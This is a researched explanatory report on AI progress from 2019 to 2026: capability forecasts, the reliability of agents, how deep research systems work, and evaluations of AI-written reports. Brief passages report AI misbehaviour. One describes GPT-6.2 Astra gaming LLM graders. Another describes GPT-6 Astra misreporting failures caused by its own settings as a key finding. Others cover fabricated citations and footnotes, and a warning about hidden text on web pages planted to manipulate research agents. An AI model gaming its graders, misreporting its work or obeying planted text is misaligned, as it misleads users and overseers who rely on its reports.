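# AI progress from short text to research reports, code and synthetic video and audio, and what it says about the next few years

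## What the trend is and how a forecast is drawn from it

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, software, pictures, video or sound on request. The best of them improved so much between 2019 and 2026 that many forecasts about AI over the next few years are largely extrapolations of that improvement.

In February 2019 GPT-2, then the leading text generator, could stay coherent for about a page, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). A deep research system in December 2026 searches many sources by itself and writes a long report with citations. Code tools in 2019 completed the line a programmer was typing. OpenAI reported in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that its researchers now use coding agents to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Video generators in 2019 produced a second or two of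 small, blurry footage, while the Chinese model MAGI-2 generates half a minute of high-definition video in one pass, according to Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026). Speech software in 2019 read typed sentences aloud. MAGI-2 generates dialogue, sound effects and music along with the pictures, and gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) reports that built-in sound is now standard among video models.

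### The basic terms

A *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To write, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages.

The pieces are called *tokens*. A token is on average a little shorter than an English word. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several.

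The *context window* is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. The user's instructions, any documents and the model's own output so far must fit inside it. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, which partly explains why its writing lost coherence after about a page.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor and learned from more than ten times the data, which together imply roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

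In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. Because the method needs a score, it works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, such as writing a program that has to pass tests or a formal proof. It is harder to apply to judgment tasks, where experts have to decide what is good or the answer becomes clear only later. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

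An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It searches the web or executes code, reads the result, and decides what to do next. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a chatbot exchange is usually short and self-contained, whereas an agent can work alone for minutes or hours.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Once the top models all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. Benchmark results can be converted into a more intuitive unit, such as the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time.

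### From a curve to a forecast

A trend forecast needs a starting value, a growth rate and a date. Cotra (2026) works through one in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would turn five hours into twenty, so the trend pointed to somewhat less than twenty hours by the end of 2026.

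A horizon of H hours that doubles every D months grows to H × 2^(t/D) hours after t months. The result is very sensitive to D. Five hours becomes about 16 in a year with the seven-month doubling time that Wijk and colleagues estimated for the period since 2019, and 40 with the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's plot. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster than the long-run one and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

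The arithmetic is simple. Whether anyone should believe the answer depends on four premises:

1. The outputs improved steadily.
2. The improvement has known causes.
3. Those causes will last for some years.
4. The thing measured is the thing the forecast is about.

If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. If a premise fails, the forecast may be too high or too low, depending on how it fails.

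The record of steady improvement is longest for text and software, and much shorter for video. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company's first Sora model, from February 2024, was the first time video generation started to seem like it was working. Less than three years of progress in video is weak support for extrapolating far ahead.

The premise would fail if progress had come in a few jumps with flat stretches between them. It would also fail, less visibly, if equal distances on the chart did not stand for equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs for it. It found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes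 to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The usual assumption holds fairly well outside that range, and leading models moved beyond the range some time ago. The finding therefore casts more doubt on how fast past progress was than on whether the present curve is straight.

The newest points on a curve can also be too uncertain to interpret. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite contained few very long tasks and the model had nearly saturated it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues have since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) they still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure.

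Knowing what causes a trend may give a reason to expect it to continue, which the trend alone does not. At the time of GPT-2, one candidate cause was the size of the network. Radford (2019), the technical paper on the model, reported that performance across tasks rose log-linearly with network size, meaning that each doubling in size produced roughly the same gain. OpenAI predicted that more compute and data would bring further gains, and researchers later expressed such regularities mathematically as scaling laws. Reinforcement learning has since become a second cause of progress, particularly in coding and mathematics.

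This premise would fail if scores had risen for reasons that do not carry over to other tasks. Developers sometimes train models to a particular benchmark, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists this among the causes of the gap between scores and real usefulness. Gains can also be real but narrow. If the recent ones come mainly from practice on tasks that a computer can mark, they may be slow to reach tasks that it cannot. METR's November tests give this worry some support. Models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

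The forecast depends on the causes of the trend lasting. More compute requires money, chips and electricity, and any of them could run short. Developers could also run out of good training data or of tasks whose results can be reliably checked. Any of these shortages would slow progress below the trend, even if the forecaster was right about the past.

The trend could also bend upwards if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warns that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably not keep up with the growth in code written or experiments run.

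Forecasts are usually about jobs, companies or scientific discovery, but they usually rely on benchmark data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark results now differ widely from real-world results. Naam converted the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's single score for general ability based on many benchmarks, into METR-style time horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as those implied by OpenAI's data on its internal work, and 41 times as long as those implied by Google's.

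Those ratios probably overstate the gap. They are converted from another index, not taken from METR's direct measurements, and real work includes tasks that nobody could complete as written. If more than a fifth of an office's tasks are like that, no model can reach an 80% success rate there at any task length. Naam addresses both objections, and the direction of the gap is easier to accept than its size. OpenAI's figures also show that success varies widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help and did well at monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

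Cotra points out that agents have also done better than a naive reading of their measured time horizons would have suggested. They have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though the tasks were very well specified and the results were imperfect.

### Demonstration, typical performance and reliability

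Even with the right kind of task, "what AI can do" can mean three things. A *demonstration* is the best output that someone chose to show. *Typical performance* is the average result over ordinary attempts. *Reliability* is how consistently a system gives an acceptable result, including when a user repeats or rewords the request.

Suppose a company tests two coding agents on the same ten software bugs, giving each agent ten attempts at every bug.

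| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed on all ten attempts | 2 | 6 |
| Bugs fixed on six attempts of ten | 6 | 0 |
| Bugs fixed on two attempts of ten | 2 | 0 |
| Bugs never fixed | 0 | 4 |
| **Fixed at least once** (demonstration) | 100% | 60% |
| **Average success over 100 attempts** (typical performance) | 60% | 60% |
| **Fixed every time** (reliability) | 20% | 60% |

A salesperson could truthfully show a film of Agent A fixing every bug on the list. A programmer who used it for a week would find that it worked slightly more than half the time, and a manager leaving it to run overnight could count on it for two bugs out of ten. Agent B has the same average and would look less impressive on film, but it is much easier to use because its owner soon learns which bugs to give it.

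Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the failure rate of AI agents at roughly one attempt in three. That average could describe an agent that fails the same third of tasks every time or one that occasionally fails at any task. The 50% time horizon doesn't distinguish between the two either.

The GPT-2 samples that OpenAI released in 2019 were demonstrations. OpenAI disclosed that staff had chosen them by hand, that a good sample took a few tries, and that about half the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make and received a finished video with a twist ending on the first attempt. This is better evidence than the GPT-2 samples because the video was not picked from several tries. But the model was free to choose its own subject, which employers' requests seldom allow.

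Typical performance depends heavily on how strictly the work is marked. Hong and colleagues gave leading models real tasks from their own office at Epoch AI and marked the output as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, counts a project only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects at the benchmark's release and 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Typical performance is therefore rising quickly from a low base, even under a strict rule.

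Researchers have measured reliability much less often. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test on real AI research problems, an agent had occasional very good runs but beat the best existing method on the main sub-task in only 1 run of 15, and completed 26.5% of sub-tasks on average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability over time, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They also reworded the instructions and made some tools fail. One of their measures, outcome consistency, is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. By this measure, Agent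 A in the invented example scores 0.30 and Agent B scores 1.

Over those two years, accuracy rose a great deal but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they often failed to repeat a success. The study used only two benchmarks, and its newest models are already several releases old. Still, extending the reliability curve would have led to a forecast of much slower progress than extending the accuracy curve of the same models.

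Small error rates add up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. How much these errors matter depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite such errors because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. Nobody reviews the work of a customer-service agent that issues refunds unattended. A 90% success rate can therefore be unacceptable in an agent that replaces a worker, even though it is high enough for a useful assistant.

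## How AI systems came to write long research reports

When a passage grew longer than GPT-2's short context window, its opening dropped out of the model's input. But samples also went wrong well within the window. OpenAI reported repetition, unnatural changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. The model could not revise what it had written, so each mistake became part of the text it was continuing and tended to lead to more.

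### GPT-3 and the news-article test

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. To test its prose, the researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each, after giving it three other news articles as examples. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best ones. About 80 Americans read a mixture of human and GPT-3 articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine". Other groups did the same for smaller models.

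Excluding "I don't know" answers, readers were right 86% of the time when the test used a deliberately bad model, 76% with the smallest version of GPT-3 and 52% with the largest. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, based on 12 Reuters stories, and accuracy was again 52%.

Later studies had similar results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators correctly judged whether a person or the model had written a text 57.9% of the time for GPT-2 and 49.9% for GPT-3. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl collected judgments from 1,054 people on news text by six models. The participants could not reliably identify the machine-written text, even when the model was quite small. The test therefore had little room left to measure progress by 2020.

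It was also a test of style. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines, so it had to make up the details, and most readers did not notice. Writing 500 words was also not very demanding. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-3 still repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence over long enough passages.

### Instructions, longer windows and reasoning

GPT-3 was also hard to direct. Given the first sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it. This was a reasonable continuation, and the model had only learned to continue text. The experiment used three example articles to get around this problem.

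Developers solved it with further training, in two stages. First, people write good responses to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in early 2022, and ChatGPT later that year. A user could now ask for a report with five headings and expect to get one. The method's weakness for reports is that people reward what looks good to them, which can include a well-written paragraph with a wrong figure in it.

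Context windows also grew over the same years. Google's agent of April 2026 accepts 1,048,576 tokens, 1,024 times GPT-2's window, and can write up to 65,536 tokens, or roughly 48,000 words, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*. But *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) points out that models with long windows do not reliably use evidence from every part of the input, and that sources, reasoning and drafts must all fit in the same window.

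The third change was the use of reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning before answering, which lets them try an approach, detect that it fails and go back. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. Google's first research product initially used a model without this training. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* reports that a reasoning model dramatically improved the product by spending longer on planning each step, though Google gives no figures for the gain.

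### The first products

A model that writes only from what it learned in training cannot cite its sources properly or know about later events. Researchers have been connecting models to search tools since WebGPT in 2021. By 2024, Stanford's STORM could write long articles with citations. According to *Lacuna* (2026), STORM looked for different perspectives on a topic, simulated someone asking questions from those perspectives, and wrote from the resulting outline.

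Google released Deep Research, the first major commercial product for writing research reports, on 11 December 2024. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) describes a system that drew up a plan for the user to revise or approve, then searched, read and searched again for a few minutes before writing a report with links.

OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with a product of the same name. It took 5 to 30 minutes to run and used a version of the o3 reasoning model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), this training taught the model to plan a search and to backtrack when it found something unexpected. OpenAI also warned that the model sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey its uncertainty.

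### One policy question, step by step

Suppose a city council asks a deep research system whether to charge drivers for entering the city centre.

The system should first *clarify* the question by finding out, for example, whether the council wants less traffic, cleaner air or more revenue, and how large the city is. It then writes a fuller version of the request with these details, which every later step relies on. If the system guesses wrongly here, it may write a good report that answers the wrong question.

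Next it makes a *plan* that divides the request into smaller questions: what similar charges did to traffic elsewhere, who ended up paying, what the scheme would cost to run, and what legal powers the council has. *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how Anthropic's product did this in mid-2025. A lead agent saved the plan outside its context window, because the system cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then gave each part of the work to a subagent, a separate model with its own context window, along with an objective, an output format and limits on the task.

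The lead agent's vague assignments caused problems. When it told several subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Early versions also launched as many as 50 subagents for a simple question.

In the *search* step, a subagent sends queries and gets back a list of pages it might open. Anthropic's agents tended to write long, specific queries that found very little, so its engineers told them to start broad and then narrow the search. Human testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose content farms (sites written to rank highly in search engines) over academic papers that ranked lower. An agent doing research for the council could read a parking company's blog and miss the official evaluation of another city's scheme.

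The subagent then reads the pages and takes notes. This carries a security risk, as Google warns that its Gemini Deep Research agent may come across malicious web pages and documents with hidden text meant to manipulate its output. Errors can also enter through the notes, because a subagent passes on only a short summary. This saves space in the lead agent's context window but discards most of the material. For example, an evaluation might find that traffic across the charging boundary fell by a fifth. If the summary leaves out the boundary, the lead agent receives the much stronger claim that traffic in the city fell by a fifth, and it has no way of noticing the error because it never saw the page.

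The lead agent then uses the notes to *revise the plan*. If it finds that studies disagree about the effect on poorer drivers, it might send another subagent to investigate. It might also decide that it has enough information and stop. Some of Anthropic's agents kept going after they had enough results, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Agents can also search too little, which is harder to spot. The Meituan team warns that early findings can bias the whole account and narrow later searches, so a system that reads two favourable evaluations first may never look hard for an unfavourable one.

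The system now *drafts* the report from the plan and the notes, and it can leave out facts it has already found. Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, broke reports into individual claims and compared them with the evidence the systems had retrieved. Strong systems sometimes left out key evidence and credited claims to the wrong sources, even when their overall scores stayed the same.

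Research systems often add citations last. In Anthropic's system, a separate agent received the finished report and the documents and looked for where citations belonged. The legal research system described in *LawCompass* (2026) also leaves citation labels to its final agent, which first removes duplicate evidence. An agent looking for a source to fit a finished sentence may cite a page that covers the same subject but doesn't support the claim. Wu instead extracts facts from the sources first and keeps each fact linked to its source while the model writes. Using this method for the writing step in three existing systems, with everything else unchanged, cut invented claims by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5.

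Finally, the system *checks* the draft and corrects it. The research tool in *Lacuna* compares the draft with the original request, and Google's product checks its own draft for faults several times. Comparing the council's report with the request would show that the report had nothing on legal powers, but it would not catch the mistake about the charging boundary, which someone could find only by reopening the evaluation.

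### Searches, pages and tokens

Google estimates that a typical question to its own agent takes about 80 searches, 250,000 tokens of input and 60,000 of output, and costs $1 to $3. Eighty searches split evenly over the council's four sub-questions would be 20 each.

Google doesn't say how many pages the agent reads, but we can guess from the token counts. Between 50% and 70% of the input is cached, meaning the model processed it at an earlier step, which leaves 75,000 to 125,000 new tokens. At an assumed 2,000 tokens a page, the agent reads the equivalent of about 40 to 60 pages for the council. A 5,000-word report would take up only about 7,000 of the 60,000 output tokens, and the rest presumably goes on plans, queries and reasoning. Google's more thorough version, Deep Research Max, uses up to about 160 searches and 900,000 input tokens, and costs $3 to $7.

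Other systems use far more. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (Chen and Bao, 2026) measured an open system with three kinds of agent on a benchmark of 100 expert-written research tasks. The system averaged 45 searches and 3.8 million tokens per report with open models, and 105 searches and 7 million tokens with GPT-5 in the lead role. Nearly all of those tokens were input. An agent normally receives its accumulated material again at every step, so the same page can be counted many times.

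Token use can also vary between runs of the same prompt. In *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports a range of 120,000 to 500,000 tokens per run.

### Teams of agents

The products of late 2026 still follow the same loop but give users more control. OpenAI's lets people restrict searches to trusted sites, connect other apps, and interrupt a run to redirect it. Google's can add charts and work from private documents. It usually finishes within 20 minutes and can run for an hour at most. Developers also train models more directly for this task. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* attributes the agent's accuracy to reinforcement learning on multi-step searches.

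The larger change is in how systems divide the work. LongCat-DeepResearch, which the Meituan team described in September 2026, gives its agents roles like those of an editorial staff. Several planners search the web independently and each propose a structure for the report. A judge merges the proposals, a critic looks for gaps, and a reviser fills them. Researchers then work in parallel, each with the full plan and one section to investigate and write. Because the same agent reads the sources and writes the section, it does not have to condense its evidence into a summary for another agent. A global editor reads the assembled draft and decides where repeated material belongs, and local editors make the changes.

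The team traced one run, a review of methods for managing investment portfolios. The critic found that the 19-subsection plan omitted a line of work called deep portfolio theory, and the reviser added it. Two researchers then described the same findings on stock returns, so the global editor kept the full account in one section and cut the other to a short mention with a cross-reference. In the finished report, that cross-reference pointed to "S1.5", a label that no longer appeared on any heading. The report also missed some topics that the benchmark required.

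Most of the benefit seems to come from planning. The team removed parts of the system in turn and compared average scores on subsets of two benchmarks. The average fell by 4.4 points out of 100 with the planning stage cut down to one planner and a reviser, by 1.8 with one researcher writing the entire report, and by 0.6 without the editors.

With the same LongCat model, moving from a single agent to the full team raised the average score on three benchmarks from 47 to 58. Replacing the model with a newer one raised it only to 62. Automatic judges gave these scores, and one company's results may not hold for others. But if the scores are roughly right, much of the recent improvement in AI-written reports came from reorganising the work. Such gains can arrive quickly, but there is less reason to expect them to repeat every year than gains from larger training runs.

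Some of the team's advantage may also come from using more computation. Anthropic found that its multi-agent system beat a single agent by 90% on an internal test, but that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. On a benchmark of hard-to-find information, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance.

AI systems can save tokens by revising an old report instead of writing a new one. Chen and Bao's system stored each report with its evidence, checked which sources had changed, and rewrote only the affected sections. With open models and yearly updates, this used up to 33% fewer tokens and 61% fewer searches than starting again, with no loss of quality. The saving depended on updating often. When the old report was ten years out of date, revising it took about 45% more tokens than writing a new one.

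## How good AI-written reports are

"Think-tank quality" is a convenient label for a good AI-written report, but it is too vague to test. A think tank researches policy and publishes its advice, and its editors expect several different things of a report. Splitting the label into six parts makes it testable:

1. *True claims.* The statements of fact are correct.
2. *Supporting citations.* The page behind each link contains the claim that the report attaches to it.
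3. *Coverage.* The report deals with everything the question requires, including points the client did not think to mention.
4. *Original analysis.* The report works something out from the evidence, such as an estimate or an experimental result, and the reasoning holds.
5. *Judgment.* The author gives most space to what matters most and does not rest much on weak evidence.
6. *Acceptance.* An editor would publish the report without reworking it.

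A report can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the report on charging drivers includes the claim that a similar scheme cut traffic across the charging boundary by a fifth. The figure may be correct, but the link beside it may lead to a page about bus fares. Or the figure and the link may both be right, but the report may have ten pages on traffic and only one sentence on whether the council can legally charge drivers.

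### Benchmarks of research reports

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2025) tested commercial research products on 100 tasks written by specialists in 22 fields. To check citations, a language model extracted each statement that came with a link and judged whether the linked page supported it. To score insight, a model marked each report alongside a reference report. The product's score was its percentage of the two reports' combined marks, so 50 means its report was marked equal to the reference.

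| Product (mid-2025) | Citations that held up | Supported statements per report | Insight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 90% | 31 | 39.4 |
| Google | 81% | 111 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI | 78% | 41 | 45.3 |

By these figures, a typical OpenAI report had about 52 linked statements, and the linked pages didn't support 11 or 12 of them. A typical Google report had about 137, of which 25 were unsupported. An unsupported statement may still be true, but readers have to find the evidence themselves. Perplexity's reports had the most dependable links but the weakest insight, so a high citation score doesn't guarantee good analysis.

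The insight scores also look better than they are. Google's own system wrote the reference reports, so a score near 50 means a product matched an AI report from spring 2025, not a report by a human analyst.

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, graded reports with checklists instead. Specialists spent more than 2,800 hours writing over 2,500 criteria for a set of research requests. The best products, again from Google and OpenAI, met less than 68% of the criteria on average. They lost marks mainly by missing context that the request only implied and by reasoning poorly about what they found.

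*DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) drew its criteria from articles published by experts, and even the strongest systems met fewer than half of those criteria. This is a demanding test of coverage, because a published article contains many points that no client would think to list. It is also slightly unfair, since a good report that took a different approach from the expert's would lose marks.

How well models do at analysis depends on how much of the work the task lays out in advance. Hughes and Alexander (2026) tested models on 40 complete projects, each with its own marking scheme, in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*. Results varied considerably between models, but most recent ones did well on the structured tasks.

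Language models do much of the grading on benchmarks like these, and a system can learn to produce what they rate highly. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at this, though the result may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is a reason to trust a rising score less when no specialist has read the reports.

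### Invented references

The best-known failure in a commissioned report was in Deloitte's review of the Australian system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Australia's employment department agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review and published it in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book that did not exist. He later found up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

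In October 2025 Deloitte issued a corrected version of the report, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee, according to the Associated Press. The department said the recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, a client who finds a made-up judgment has little reason to trust the parts that are harder to check.

The model was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so the case is poor evidence about what AI systems write now. It is better evidence about review, since nobody at Deloitte or the department caught the fabrications before publication, although looking up a book or a judgment takes minutes.

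Newer systems can do some of that checking themselves. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. The model researched and wrote a website covering 35 major works, and had other agents criticise every word and compare the claims with the sources. Mollick then checked the site himself and with other advanced models, and found no major errors.

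One professor's check of one project cannot establish an error rate. Still, the result is far better than GPT-2's samples, which described fires burning under water, and Mollick writes that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. The Auden project had other faults. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or word choice mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them.

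### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI asked its own staff three times in 2026 whether an employer would use an AI's work. Most benchmarks don't measure this.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes the first trial, which was small. The researcher Anson Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI agents to do each of three tasks. One was to write an article for Epoch's newsletter on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Ho had already written that article, so Claude Opus 4.5 did not have to come up with the idea. It received the survey questions, the outcomes and all the results, and could read earlier articles to learn the style.

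The first draft had no graphs or links to sources and left out some of the survey's questions. It also gave explanations that the data did not support. For example, forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark, and Claude explained this by saying that such tests had received less public attention than coding or mathematics tests. Ho could find no justification for this claim.

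Ho then gave Claude two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, as colleagues would on a human draft. Claude added the graphs and links, but some of the graph labels were in the wrong place, the prose was still stilted, and the article still had many inaccuracies. Ho decided it would be easier to start from scratch.

The AI tools also failed at the other two tasks. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed widely from those of the real model. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of a finished article into the newsletter's editor, then made up the footnotes.

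Ho gave AI a 5% chance of writing such an article to a usable standard by the end of 2026, with two rounds of comments allowed, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. Ho's 50% dates for the other tasks were late 2027 for the economic website and mid-2028 for publishing an article. Ho found writing the article easier than building the website, but expected AI to learn to do it later, because writing depends on judgment and software offers AI companies a much larger market. But much of Claude's trouble came from analysing data, drawing graphs and not knowing Ho's preferences, and Ho expected AI to improve quickly at the coding side of that work.

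In October, Hong and colleagues ran a larger test, with six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

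Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% without producing a single acceptable output. This is possible because an editor needs nearly everything to be right at once. If a report had to meet 20 independent criteria, a model would need about a 97% chance of meeting each one to have an even chance of meeting them all. Hong and colleagues add that the 65% may consist largely of the easier criteria, so it does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

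The leading models did best at coding and data analysis. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, struggled even with well-defined tasks like these. Both kinds of model fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results.

One error shows why interpretation is so hard to check. GPT-6 Astra had to test other language models in a small trial before a full study. It set their token budget, the amount of text each could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, even though its own settings had caused them.

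A fact-checker could have passed that report, because the 22% was correct and could be confirmed from the logs. Only someone who understood how such experiments work would have asked whether the models had run out of room. The equivalent in the council's case would be a report that gave the correct fall in traffic after a charge began but attributed it to the charge, when roadworks had closed the main bridge that month.

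In a milder example from graphic design, Epoch showed Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model put too much information in the chart for it to communicate well, while Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple one.

Epoch found that AI could take over one task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. Removing it probably makes the 65% slightly too low.

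Epoch tested again in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability.

The three tests used different tasks and marking, so they do not give a growth rate, but the faults did become subtler. In February Claude left out graphs, and by October the leading models were making mistakes that took a researcher to recognise. Epoch is a single organisation with exacting standards, and its staff were judging whether AI could do their own jobs.

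Others have been more willing to accept AI's work. *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable* reports that GPT-6 Astra produced writing and consulting work the reviewers wanted to keep, though it tended to add text nobody had asked for. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts compare AI and human work without knowing which is which. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on this benchmark before Ho's trial. Ho's explanation is that benchmark tasks are cleaner and more self-contained than office work.

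### Original research

A think tank's best reports contain something new, and the evidence on whether AI-written reports can do the same is mixed. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist, a system that takes a project from first idea to finished paper. It wrote three machine-learning papers that went to reviewers at an academic conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

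Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, considers peer review an unreliable measure of such papers, and he and his colleagues devised a stricter test. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language article from Nature's publisher, describes their "shadow evaluation". The team chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an AI system the research question behind each. The system had to do its own study and write a paper. The original researchers, who knew the problem far better than a busy reviewer would, then judged the result.

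The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could create subagents, search the web, run experiments and get feedback from simulated reviewers. It had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network.

The AI handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, wrote a respectable literature review, and made some modest findings. It caught its own fabrications and did not cheat to improve its results. But the original authors gave the papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

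According to Huxiu, the system settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when a method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused. OpenAI trained a model in 2025 to backtrack during a web search, but abandoning an idea after days of experiments is evidently harder.

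Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges were scoring a rival attempt at their own research question. Some researchers argued that tighter controls around the model would fix part of the problem. Kapoor's team is still improving the system, so the scores are best read as results for one mid-2026 design.

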